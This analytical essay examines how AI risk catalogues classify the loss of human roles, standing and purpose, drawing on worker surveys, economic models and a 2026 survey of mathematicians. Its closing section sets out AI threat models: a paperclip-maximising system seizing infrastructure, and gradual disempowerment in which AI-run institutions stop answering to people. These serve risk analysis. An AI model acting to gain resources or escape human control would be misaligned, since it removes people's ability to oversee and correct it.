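For their taxonomy, Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 academic documents and identified 13 systemic risks, as the EU AI Act defines the term. They list the risks alphabetically and do not judge how plausible or severe each one is. The most relevant is "irreversible change", which covers deep, long-term damage to a society's structures, cultural norms and relationships between people. This damage could be difficult or impossible to undo.

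This is one of the few classes that take permanence into account, and version B fits it well. Version A, in which people recover their roles within a generation, might fit too, because a change that takes a generation to undo is difficult to reverse. Separating the two versions would require a stricter definition.

Uuk and colleagues also list 50 *sources* of systemic risk, which cause or contribute to the harm. One is the progressive replacement of human roles, which they say can lead to "societal disruption". The list therefore treats losing a role as a cause of harm, not as a harm in itself. In version B, people have lost their roles, but society is healthy, rich and calm. An analyst who followed this part of the taxonomy strictly would find nothing wrong, because the source is present but the disruption is not.

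Another source on the list is the difficulty of perceiving subtle or slow harm. Lost standing is harder to perceive than most harms because nobody records how much people admire one another.

Newspapers might notice such changes before policymakers do. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied English-language news coverage from 27 countries. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 short summaries of AI's negative impacts by hand. They started with a taxonomy that other researchers had derived from eight government and 16 company policies, and added a class whenever a summary didn't fit.

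They added 16 classes, including "humanness risks", the loss or diminishment of human qualities such as creativity, emotional depth and authentic relationships. Journalists had reported this kind of harm, but the taxonomy based on official policies had no class for it. Humanness risks accounted for only 27 of the 1,060 summaries (about 2.5%), compared with 140 for economic risks, which include lost jobs.

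Allaham and colleagues grouped humanness risks with mental health and overreliance under "cognitive risks", and put economic risks under "societal risks". They then had an AI model label the remaining summaries, and found cognitive risks in 14.2% of the articles that reported harm and societal risks in 50.6%. The 14.2% is a poor measure of humanness risks in particular, because it also covers mental health and overreliance. It is also rough, because in a test against the human coders, about a third of the summaries that the model labelled as cognitive belonged elsewhere.

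Allaham and colleagues group the loss of human qualities with cognitive risks, which suggests that the damage happens inside individual minds. They acknowledge that this grouping reflects their own interpretation and that others are possible. A loss of standing would fit poorly under "cognitive" because standing consists of what other people think of a person. For example, a poet may lose standing when her readers stop caring whether a human wrote the poem, even if she is as creative as ever.

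The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the subject between a section on the labour market and another on autonomy. The labour section covers employment, wages, hiring, skills and inequality. The autonomy section defines autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, made up of *authenticity* (having values and motives that are really one's own), *agency* (being able and free to act on one's choices) and *competence* (understanding, planning and self-control). A person could have all three even if nobody else needed or respected them.

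One finding in the autonomy section does bear on needed roles. In a clinical study, three months after doctors began using AI, they were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. We cannot tell from one study over a few months how far skills would eventually decline. But if the effect is general and continues, a society in version A could move into version B while everyone still assumed that people could take their old jobs back.

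The report also considers whether damage to many people's autonomy could accumulate across the economy, politics and society until it crosses a threshold and causes wider harm. It calls such possibilities "highly speculative" and notes that researchers have no good way to detect or measure them. That is a fair description of the evidence, but a slow loss that nobody can measure will tend to look speculative even while it is happening.

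### A profession that keeps its pay

Suppose AI systems become famous for reading X-rays better than radiologists do, and radiologists lose public esteem but nothing else. Hospitals still need them for difficult cases, and they keep their jobs, their pay and the final say. But patients now ask what the computer found, and an aunt who used to boast about her nephew the radiologist no longer mentions him.

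| Catalogue | Nearest class | Does the loss fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Devaluation of human effort | Yes, by the short definition |
| IBM | Impact on human dignity | Only if radiologists think less of themselves |
| Uuk and colleagues | Irreversible change | Not for one profession |
| Allaham and colleagues | Humanness risks | Probably not |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Labour market impacts | No, because jobs and pay are unchanged |

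The repository has the clearest place for this loss, since people now appreciate a human skill less. Another coder might still treat respect as part of job quality and choose the subdomain on inequality and employment instead. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether people outside the team would sort risks the same way.

IBM's entry covers the radiologists' loss if they believe the AI is better and feel worthless, but not if they remain proud of their work while everyone else stops admiring it. The same loss of esteem could therefore count as a risk at one hospital but not at another whose staff are less sensitive.

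Uuk and colleagues require a systemic risk to be a large-scale threat to society, so one profession's loss of reputation is too small to qualify. If doctors, lawyers, engineers and musicians all lost esteem in the same decade and nobody expected it to return, that would be a profound change in cultural norms and could qualify. The taxonomy doesn't specify how many professions must be affected.

The coders of the news study would have more trouble classifying this loss. The radiologists are no less creative or emotionally deep than before, so they have lost none of the human qualities listed in the definition of humanness risks. Their jobs are safe, so the harm isn't economic. Unless the loss made them ill or unhappy, the coders would probably put it under "other".

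The labour section of the International AI Safety Report covers a loss of dignity, standing or purpose only if it affects employment or wages, and even then the figures might mislead. If such a loss made fewer students want to become radiologists, hospitals could face a shortage and have to pay more. Someone who studied only wages would then conclude that the profession was doing better.

### One harm in several classes

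Most real cases involve several losses at once. Sarah Michele, the translator in Wales, earns less for each job, which belongs under inequality and job quality. If a company trained its software on translations like hers, that belongs under devalued effort. When she corrects a machine's draft, the software has already made most of the choices, which might count as lost agency. She lives with all of these losses together, but an official responsible for any one of them would see a modest problem.

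Splitting the subject across three subdomains also makes it look less common than it is. The most common of the three appears in 44% of frameworks, but by the repository's coding, 46 of the 74 frameworks (62%) have an entry in at least one, and only seven have entries in all three. The 62% figure overstates attention to dignity, standing and purpose, because many of the entries are about copyright or wages. No single percentage in the repository therefore measures interest in what AI might do to people's place in society.

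Splitting these losses into separate categories can also hide how they interact, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository doesn't record interactions. Low pay may be easier to bear in a respected job, such as nursing or the clergy, and losing a job may hurt less if a family or a choir still depends on the person. Someone who loses pay, respect and usefulness together may therefore suffer more than the sum of the three separate losses.

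It still makes sense to split the harm, because each part needs different evidence and a different remedy. A court can decide whether a company copied Michele's work, a trade union can negotiate a minimum rate for corrections, and a software designer can let translators write the first draft themselves. Any of these could succeed even if the others failed. A single class called "loss of dignity" would bring back the vagueness that Rueda and colleagues criticize, and a developer working from a checklist would have little idea how to address it.

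Splitting also prevents double counting. If a framework listed the same 10,000 lost jobs under inequality, dignity and purpose, a reader could mistakenly count 30,000.

But these advantages depend on every part of a loss fitting into a category. Suppose Michele won her court case, received a fair rate and wrote her own first drafts. She might still find that her clients could do without her and that her neighbours no longer thought of translation as a skill. The repository's short definition of devalued effort covers the neighbours' opinion, but none of the repository's 24 subdomains directly covers the fact that her clients don't need her.

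Catalogues might work better if each risk could carry several labels. Coders could file Michele's case under pay, copying and agency, and researchers could find every case that combines the three. But the percentages would no longer add up to 100, and coders would probably disagree more often. The radiologists have lost only esteem, so extra labels would help with their case only if one of them covered standing.

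## Loss of purpose as a class of risk, and the evidence for it

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treats the loss of purpose as a separate class of risk. In a June 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he lists three bad outcomes of superintelligent AI, which is AI superior to all humans in every domain. In existential risk (x-risk), everyone is dead. In suffering risk (s-risk), everyone wishes they were dead, perhaps because somebody malevolent has cured ageing to torture people for longer. In ikigai risk (i-risk), people are alive but have lost their meaning. AI systems do all the jobs and are more creative, so it is "not obvious what you have to contribute".

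Yampolskiy uses the Japanese word *ikigai* in two ways. In the interview, it means an occupation that pays, that a person is good at and that society needs. *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, by Ziesche and Yampolskiy, translates it as "reason or purpose to live" and says Western writers often misinterpret it. The paper separates the activities that make life feel worthwhile (*ikigai taishō*), which can be as small as a walk in the countryside or looking after a pet, from the feeling itself (*ikigai kan*).

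Whether people in the test case have lost their ikigai depends on which meaning is used. If ikigai requires an occupation that society needs, everyone in all three versions has lost it. If it is any reason to live, a retired surgeon who walks her dog every morning may still have one. Ziesche and Yampolskiy define an i-risk scenario as one in which a high number of people have no ikigai at all, so the test case qualifies only if most people find nothing to replace their work.

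### A kind of harm on a scale of severity

Grey and Segerie cover i-risk only in an optional note in their section on severity, after catastrophic and existential risks. The note describes people who are safe and comfortable but have no sense of purpose. The next optional note covers s-risks, which they call a special class of existential risks, but they don't say whether i-risks are existential too. The main text has separate sections on mass unemployment and on "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. A reader who skipped the optional notes would therefore learn about two likely causes of lost purpose but might not learn that the loss of purpose is itself treated as a risk.

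The definition of i-risk describes a kind of harm and doesn't specify how long the loss must last or how bad it must be. The position of the note still suggests that i-risk is a grade of severity, and Ziesche and Yampolskiy call it "a distinct level of risks". Grey and Segerie also include a cause in the definition, since their i-risks arise when AI becomes more capable than people at all meaningful activities. But a town can suffer the same harm on a smaller scale, without any AI, when its only mine closes.

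| Version | If ikigai means needed work | If ikigai means any reason to live |
|---|---|---|
| A: recoverable | Lost for a generation | Lost only if people find nothing else |
| B: permanent, humans keep control | Lost permanently | The same |
| C: permanent, control lost | Lost permanently | The same, though powerlessness may remove some reasons |

Version C is not an x-risk as Yampolskiy uses the term in the interview, because nobody dies. He also mentions a variant in which people are safe but decide nothing, "like animals in a zoo", but doesn't clearly say whether it is an i-risk or something separate. The class can therefore include anything from one bad generation to the permanent end of self-government, so it is a poor guide to what to prevent first. It is more useful as a kind of harm, like injury or financial loss, that assessors can grade by scope and duration.

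Grading loss of purpose would require a way to measure it, and Ziesche and Yampolskiy point to ikigai-9, a questionnaire of nine statements. Three of them concern other people: the respondent has some impact on someone, contributes to someone or to society, and is needed by something or someone. The other six cover topics such as happiness, curiosity and the wish to learn, and a citizen of version B could sincerely agree with all six.

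Suppose people rate nine statements from 1 to 5, and a woman who used to answer 4 to all of them now answers 1 to the three about other people. Her total falls from 36 to 27. A man who is lukewarm about everything and answers 3 each time also scores 27. To tell which of them has lost a role, researchers would have to report the scores on those three statements separately.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy also suggest tracking suicide rates, drug addiction and the number of *hikikomori*, people who withdraw from society. But these have many causes, and, like the expert survey's count of deaths, they would not count someone who goes on living quietly without a purpose.

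### Losing the point before losing the job

One common economic model leaves out purpose. Commonplace's *Work Will Always Matter* summarises the model as U = f(C, L), where U is a person's happiness, C is consumption and L is leisure. In this model, work matters only because it pays for consumption and uses up leisure. The model predicts some behaviour well, since a person who would gladly take an afternoon off from a job at $5 an hour might well keep working for $1,500 an hour. But version B would be close to ideal under the model, because it gives everyone plenty of consumption and unlimited leisure.

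According to *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), economists have become more pessimistic about automation and now worry about the quality of work as well as the amount. In *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), the economist Gans asks whether a machine can make a job worse even if nobody uses the machine.

Gans assumes that, besides pay, workers value producing something useful and knowing that the result depends on them. A machine that can do the same task doesn't make their work less useful, but it makes the result depend less on them. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) explains that the model compares what a worker produces with a "perceived fallback", which is what she believes would exist without her. When a convincing machine appears, the fallback improves and her contribution looks smaller.

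As an illustration, suppose a garden designer's plans are worth $100,000 a year to her firm. If she stayed at home, the firm would have to use templates worth $40,000, so she makes a difference of $60,000. Suppose also that every $5 of difference is worth as much to her as $1 of pay. Knowing that she matters is then worth $12,000 a year to her, so she will work for as little as $50,000, which is what the firm pays her.

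A developer now demonstrates a program whose plans are worth $90,000. The designer's plans are worth only $10,000 more than the program's, and making that difference is worth only $2,000 to her. Her plans are as good as before, but apart from the pay, the job is worth $10,000 less to her, so she will stay only if she is paid at least $60,000.

The program costs $45,000 a year to run. Before the demonstration, it would have earned the firm $45,000 while she earned the firm $50,000, so it could not have competed with her even if the developer had given it away. After the demonstration, she earns the firm only $40,000, so the developer can charge almost $5,000 for a licence.

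| | Designer, before | Designer, after | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of plans | $100,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Pay or running costs | $50,000 | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| Licence fee | None | None | $5,000 |
| Firm's profit | $50,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

If the firm buys the licence, it is $10,000 a year worse off than it was before the demonstration, and the developer is $5,000 better off. The designer breaks even if she finds another job that suits her as well as this one used to. In that case, the three together lose $5,000 a year. The developer profits from a loss that falls on other people, which Gans calls a "meaning externality".

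Who bears the loss depends on how pay adjusts. If an old contract paid the designer $54,000, which is $4,000 more than she needed to stay, she would bear the first $4,000 of the loss herself. The firm would have to make up the other $6,000 or lose her.

Gans also separates the quality of a machine from its salience, or how much attention it gets. Suppose the program's plans are worth only $80,000, but the designer believes the advertisements. The program would earn the firm $35,000, so the firm keeps her and pays her $60,000. The gardens are no better, and the publicity has cost the firm $10,000.

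Gans's model also predicts, surprisingly, that developers can favour automating a meaningful, lower-paid task over a better-paid but less meaningful one. This is because people accept lower pay for meaningful work, and a machine that removes the meaning also removes this discount.

The harm is debatable when the lost meaning rested on a mistake. According to SmarterArticles, Gans acknowledges that the model counts all the meaning people experience, including meaning that would disappear if they were shown the truth. The clerk who found her reports unopened lost only a false belief that her work was used, and some people would say she is better off knowing. The garden designer's case differs because her firm did depend on her before the program existed.

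The model also assumes that workers compare themselves with the best available alternative, which people don't always do. A father can value baking a birthday cake even though he knows the shop sells better ones. Whether designers, nurses or teachers see their work the same way is an empirical question.

### What workers would miss

Some evidence comes from a 2024 study of industrial robots by Milena Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev, as described by SmarterArticles. The study combined data on robot use with surveys of workers in 20 European countries. Average robot use rose by 389% between 2005 and 2020, which corresponded to a 3.5% fall in how meaningful the average worker found the job. This is a small effect for such a large increase. The study also covers only robots that companies had installed, so it is not evidence of what a demonstration alone does.

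An experiment came closer to the mechanism in Gans's model. According to Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, people found a task less meaningful and put less effort into it when they thought AI had done the creative part. But they believed the machine had contributed to the work, whereas the machine in Gans's model may never be switched on. A stricter test would show half the participants a film of a machine doing the task, then ask everyone to do it by hand and compare how much the two groups cared.

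Fear of replacement may also contribute to burnout. SmarterArticles reports a two-wave survey of technology workers in which those who thought AI might displace them suffered more burnout. The researchers attribute this to "defensive workaholism". The effect was strongest among people who found their work most meaningful, which fits the idea that they had more to lose. But workers who depend on their salaries also fear losing their income, and the survey can't easily separate that fear from the fear of losing meaningful work.

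Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, tries to separate them by asking what people would do if the money were guaranteed. The polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. Jacobs sorted workers by what chiefly motivates them:

| Main motive | Share of workers | What they value |
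|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | One third | Purpose, learning, contributing to society |
| Transactional | 26% | Pay and benefits |
| Community | 23% | Belonging and company |
| Status | 17% | Recognition and prestige |

These groups were spread fairly evenly across occupations and income levels, so a cleaner was about as likely as a lawyer to work mainly for the money. Respondents then said whether they would give up their job for a guaranteed income. Most would do so for their present salary, but 20% would keep their job even if offered 120% of that salary. That share was 21% among low earners and 22% among high earners.

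Workers' motives made less difference to this choice than you would expect from their labels. Nearly a quarter of intrinsic workers refused the highest offer. The share among everyone else would be about 18%, if intrinsic workers are a third of all workers and a fifth of all workers refused. The median intrinsic worker wanted 80% of salary to leave, compared with 70% for the median transactional worker. After Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation and country, the average gap was about two percentage points, or five to six when the calculation allowed for people who refused every offer.

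Most people say they would happily take the money, but this isn't necessarily good news for version B. Somebody who quits today can still do things that need doing, such as helping at a food bank or looking after her grandchildren while her daughter works. Jacobs found that people who valued their jobs for non-monetary reasons were also more likely to take up volunteering or similar activities if they could no longer do their job. In version B, nothing would get worse if the volunteers stayed at home. Some people may also have turned down the offer because they didn't trust a government to keep paying, in which case their refusal is little evidence about meaning.

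Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, writes that unemployment damages mental health even when the state fully replaces people's income. In his Turkish newspaper column *İnsanlık yapay zekâ sonrası yeni anlam kaynakları bulabilecek mi?* ("Will humanity be able to find new sources of meaning after AI?"), he argues that work also gives people structure, belonging, status and a sense of contribution, which a government can't redistribute the way it redistributes money.

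Today's unemployed, however, have lost their jobs while most of their neighbours still have theirs, and part of their distress may come from feeling like the exception. That part should disappear in version B, where nobody has a needed job. Structure and belonging also look replaceable, since a choir that rehearses weekly provides both. The sense of contribution is harder to replace. To find out how much it matters by itself, researchers would need to study people who have lost only that sense, and there are few such people in the present economy.

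The risk also depends on which work AI takes. Ghia, Ranjit and Cerquitelli had 202 workers rate 171 workplace tasks, using a five-item scale based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". The more pointless people found a task, the more they wanted to hand it to AI. If employers followed these wishes, AI could make work more meaningful.

Employers may not follow them. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) finds that the tasks most exposed to AI are disproportionately ones that workers associate with creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do them. It warns of "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment, in which models write the first drafts and people rush through the corrections. The work of Sarah Michele, the Welsh translator, changed in a similar way, to correcting AI drafts.

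The risk to meaningful work seems to be new. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares two sets of estimates of which occupations machines could automate. In the 2013 estimates, the most automatable jobs were the ones people found less satisfying and meaningful. In the 2023 estimates, which account for language models, this relationship weakens or even reverses, and the exposed occupations include teachers, therapists and senior executives. However, exposure is only an estimate of what machines could do, and parents may still want a human teacher even when a program could teach the same lessons.

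### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians learned unusually quickly what it is like when machines can do the most admired part of their job. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, one of the best-known problems in discrete geometry. By July the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, was saying that AI would very shortly become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". Tsimerman was joining OpenAI's safety team, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

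Three researchers at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, then asked graduate students and postdoctoral researchers how they felt. They received 268 answers from nearly 60 institutions, about 85% of them from graduate students. The most detailed figures below come from a Hindi news report by Aaj Tak, *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* ("Will mathematicians' jobs disappear in the future?").

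| Answer | Share | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less likely to stay in academic mathematics | About 70% | Career |
| AI will make a tenure-track post much harder to get | 76.3% | Career |
| Research funding will move to private AI companies | 69% | Career |
| Less desire to struggle with hard problems | 76.5% | Purpose |
| Would not be happy if AI solved the problem they were working on | 76.5% | Any of the three |
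| Unsure whether mathematics will be an interesting and meaningful career in ten years | 59% | Purpose and career |

Only 9% thought they were more likely to stay. But The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* points out that the question was about how the odds had changed since mid-July, and that the answers don't show what people will do. A student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 80% would count the same as one who had already decided to leave. Opinions were also changing from week to week, and people upset about AI may have been more likely to respond.

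Someone can lose a career or a sense of purpose without losing the other. If universities stopped hiring, a student might still spend her evenings on number theory, as generations of amateurs have done. A tenured professor might keep his job but no longer see why he should spend three years on a theorem that a machine could prove quickly. The 76.5% whose appetite for hard problems has shrunk are closer to the professor, although some of them may just be discouraged about jobs.

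It is harder to say what people would lose if AI solved the problem they were working on. Mathematicians have always disliked it when somebody else proved a result first, and a student can lose a thesis that way. The survey result would be more informative if the researchers had also asked how people would feel about a human rival. The two cases probably differ because a student beaten by a human rival can move to another problem, whereas the same AI system might solve that one too.

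AI is already doing some damage to how mathematicians work together. The Indian Express' *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’* quotes Kaneenika Sinha, a professor in Pune, who says doctoral students are anxious about discussing unfinished work in case AI gets to the result first. Their caution may protect their careers, but it also deprives them of conversations that make research enjoyable.

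The dispute over who gets credit for AI's mathematical work could affect mathematicians' rank. In September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, after about 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours. According to Aaj Tak, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, has not recognised this one. Two New York University mathematicians who had been working on the problem asked whether OpenAI had used their unpublished research, and OpenAI denied it. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine reported that thousands of mathematicians had signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans (*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*). OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

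An authorship rule can stop a company from taking a mathematician's place on the title page, but it can't make colleagues admire her for a proof they believe a machine found. The rule protects the esteem she has earned if she did the work herself, but it would give her a rank that nobody takes seriously for long if she only typed the question.

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medallists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous ones as a benchmark, because solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. Most medallists already have secure careers and about as much standing as mathematics can offer, so their objection is harder to dismiss as an attempt to protect jobs. A cynic might still reply that they won their medals by solving hard problems and are changing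 the standard now that machines can meet it.

The reply is a little unfair, because understanding differs from a proof in one important way. Anyone can use a theorem that somebody else proved, but a person who wants to understand it has to make the effort herself, however well AI explains it. She therefore has a reason to study mathematics, though not one that makes other people need her.

For now, people are also useful as interpreters. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 AI-generated preprints in mathematics. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the editorial advisory board of the preprint server arXiv, compared them to "a notebook full of results from a deceased mathematician", which others now have to make sense of. According to The Indian Express, some students used the release to learn about open problems in their fields. Many of the more than 20 mathematicians who spoke to Understanding AI in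 July were optimistic about their own work in the near future. Some argued that even if AI became better than people at all of mathematics, this might change which goals people should pursue, but not why they might want to do mathematics.

### Purpose without needed work

People still play chess and run races. In the interview with Yampolskiy, Lex Fridman asked why the rest of humanity couldn't also hold tournaments and enjoy themselves while AI handled production. Yampolskiy called this "an option". Ziesche and Yampolskiy are more pessimistic about hobbies and expect people to be frustrated when AI produces far better work in much less time. However, machines have been far better than people at chess for years, and most chess players don't seem particularly frustrated.

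Frey accepts the example of chess and adds that people also cook, make furniture and pay a lot for live music, and that human effort may even become more valuable as machines improve. But Frey thinks this applies only to activities with a social, physical and amateur tradition. Chess was always a game, even if some people made a living from it, while back-office accounting is done only as work. An activity whose meaning came entirely from professional prestige or economic necessity loses that meaning when the prestige or necessity disappears.

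Mathematics falls somewhere between chess and accounting. It has puzzles, competitions and a long amateur tradition, so some of it would survive as a pastime. But many professionals also want to discover something that nobody knew before, and a pastime can't offer that if machines have already made the discoveries. Accountants might also lose more than expected. Few of them love spreadsheets, but some enjoy keeping a family business out of trouble, and they couldn't do that as a pastime.

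Some people regard work as an unpleasant necessity they would gladly escape. Commonplace describes this view among both Marxists and believers in free markets, and illustrates it with Genesis, where hard labour is a punishment. Asterisk's *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* uses eighteenth-century aristocrats as a case study. They did not work for pay or look to work for meaning. Some governed or fought, but court life consisted mostly of relationships, and the article predicts that these are what will matter once robots do everything else.

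Aristocrats show that people can fill their days without a job. But their idleness was a mark of rank because other people had to work, and it would not be one if everyone were idle. Many aristocrats also had something others wanted, such as land or influence with the king, which gave people a reason to seek their company.

The disagreement is partly about whether ordinary jobs are any good. *Envisioning the Future of Work* (Spencer, 2026) contrasts mainstream economists, who see work as meaningful and want technology to complement it, with "post-work" writers, who think work under capitalism is invariably meaningless and call for full automation. The survey by Jacobs counts against the post-work view, since 81% of respondents were satisfied with their jobs. It also counts against the view that work is indispensable, because most respondents would give up their jobs if they kept the same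 income.

The philosopher John Danaher takes a position between these two in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* He argues that there are good reasons to embrace a life without work, and that they become stronger as machines take over jobs. But he thinks the same technology could make life less meaningful if it spread beyond the economy. For example, a woman who loses her job to AI could devote herself to local history, but she could find less meaning in it if AI had already written the history of every street in her town. Danaher thinks people could contain this threat by integrating themselves more closely with technology.

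Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a world in which that spread is complete and human effort is unnecessary even outside paid work. A pill might replace exercise, and a robot might be a more patient parent than a human. This is a serious problem for the answer that purpose can come from family life. If a machine gave children better care, they would not need that care from their parents, in the sense of "need" used in the test case.

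Most parents would probably reject that description. A daughter wants her own father at the school play, and a better-informed stranger couldn't take his place. If this counts as being needed, some people are still needed in version B, even if nobody there needs a doctor, a scientist or a minister. Some religious practices are similar, since a monk still has reason to pray even if a machine recites the psalms faster.

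Such relationships might be enough for a good life. *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* argues that people without paid jobs would miss out on certain kinds of meaning but could find enough meaning elsewhere. A society could be content overall and still have lost something that its other pleasures don't replace, just as a widower who remarries happily has still lost his first wife.

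People also may not choose the activities that sustain them. Frey argues that meaning usually comes from effort towards a chosen goal, such as raising a child or mastering a craft, and that people tend to choose convenience even when they know the alternative is better for them. AI companions make this harder because they don't need help from their users. Helping a friend move house is inconvenient, but it gives a person the chance to be needed.

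Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose using AI to create new purposes. They imagine virtual worlds that generate activities to suit each person, such as learning new languages, studying unknown planets or, for doctors, treating simulated patients. The AI system would monitor the person's responses, adjust the activity and offer praise. They see no significant difference between collecting real stamps and collecting virtual items. This is plausible for stamps, which are mostly of interest to the collector.

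It is less plausible for the doctor. If her simulated patients feel nothing, she knows she is playing an elaborate game. If they do feel, somebody has made them ill to give her something to do. Ziesche and Yampolskiy accept that harming sentient characters would be wrong, which seems to rule out the hospital. A school might be acceptable, since conscious pupils could enjoy learning and really need a teacher, but whoever created them could presumably have given them a better teacher.

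## When slow erosion becomes an existential risk

In version B of the test case, nobody needs anything people do, but voters still decide what governments do. That may not last. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. If they no longer did, they might eventually stop answering to people, and version B would turn into version C. Losing needed roles would then affect humanity's whole future, so it would matter even to someone who sees little value in the roles themselves.

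Slow change could also end in a sudden disaster, if years of smaller harms left a society too fragile to survive a shock.

### Small harms that end in a collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or causes a decline from which it can't recover. In the usual example, somebody tells a superintelligent AI system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over computers, factories and power stations to make more. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller disruptions, which gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

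Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 10. Five separate problems each lower that limit by 1.5, which brings it down to 2.5, and because the problems also make one another worse, it falls further to 1.5. A shock of 2, which the society would once have survived easily, now destroys it. An investigator who looked only at the last shock would conclude that a minor event had ended civilisation.

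Kasirzadeh illustrates this risk with a scenario set in 2040, called the perfect storm MISTER. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. AI-generated propaganda has made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories can design dangerous pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and a universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resisted the necessary taxes. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

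Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and the crash leads to riots. After years of disinformation, people don't trust one another or their governments enough to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes in the confusion. Each government is too busy with its own crisis to help coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

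One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing the Covid-19 pandemic. But the pandemic is better evidence that trouble spreads quickly than that it lasts. The scenario makes a global collapse easier to imagine but gives less reason to think that the survivors could never rebuild.

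Critics might also say that nobody could predict how so many small harms would interact. Kasirzadeh accepts that the models needed to do this don't yet exist, but argues that the complexity is a reason to look for early warning signs. That seems right, though until there are reliable signs, it will be hard to tell a society that is close to its limit from one that has a lot of problems but isn't.

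In the test case, society doesn't collapse and everyone has a secure income. In the scenario, job losses matter because they make people poor and politics unstable. Chin describes a similar path, under the heading of gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces workers, who lose their autonomy and can no longer afford what they need to survive. The test case rules this out too. If version C is an existential catastrophe, it must be able to happen while society keeps functioning.

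### How institutions stop needing people

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues described such a process in 2025 and called it gradual disempowerment. It doesn't require a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a religion or a style of music needs people to pass it on, so one that badly harmed its followers would spread less easily. This dependence gives people some influence even where they have no formal rights.

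AI then removes the dependence. In the economy, it replaces workers and makes more of the business decisions. In culture, according to Jedlička's summary of the argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), AI systems produce a flood of content and may exploit human weaknesses. In politics, the state becomes an AI-run bureaucracy that works efficiently but gives citizens no real way to take part.

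A strike gives workers more leverage over a government the more it depends on taxing their wages. Suppose wage taxes supply half of a government's revenue. A strike that stops 80% of paid human work costs the government 40% of its revenue, so ministers have to negotiate. If AI does most of the work and wage taxes supply only 5% of revenue, the same strike costs 4%, and ministers can wait for the strikers to give up.

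Each loss makes the others harder to resist. People who can no longer strike can still campaign, but their campaign has to reach voters through media that AI systems largely write and select. If the campaign fails, the government can encourage more automation, which makes a strike even less disruptive. Eventually people may have no source of influence left to help them recover the others. Kulveit and colleagues therefore consider the loss effectively irreversible and count it as an existential catastrophe.

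The claim that institutions serve people because they need those people is only partly true. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. But pensioners vote, and the workers on whom the economy still depends expect to grow old, so this spending isn't evidence of how a state would treat people if it needed none of them. States that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison, since they need less from their taxpayers. Some of their rulers largely ignore the public, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may survive when a state comes to need its people less, if they are already in place.

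Jess Whittlestone's *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* applies the argument to employment. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman intelligence threatened humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, a remark that people on Twitter mocked. Whittlestone thinks the two dangers may be more closely related than they sound, because if AI replaces almost all human work, people may have very little control over the resources they need to survive. An economy that mostly serves AI activity might even stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that keep people alive.

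Whittlestone acknowledges that this depends on several debatable assumptions: that AI will outperform people at most cognitive tasks, that it will take over most valuable work, and that people won't keep high-level control of the AI systems in the economy. In a comment under the post, a reader challenges the first assumption, arguing that technology creates new mental skills as well as replacing old ones. Nobody could read 10,000 years ago or write a computer program 500 years ago. This is a fair point about the past, but AI might learn the new skills faster than people do. The assumption about control matters more here because version B contradicts it.

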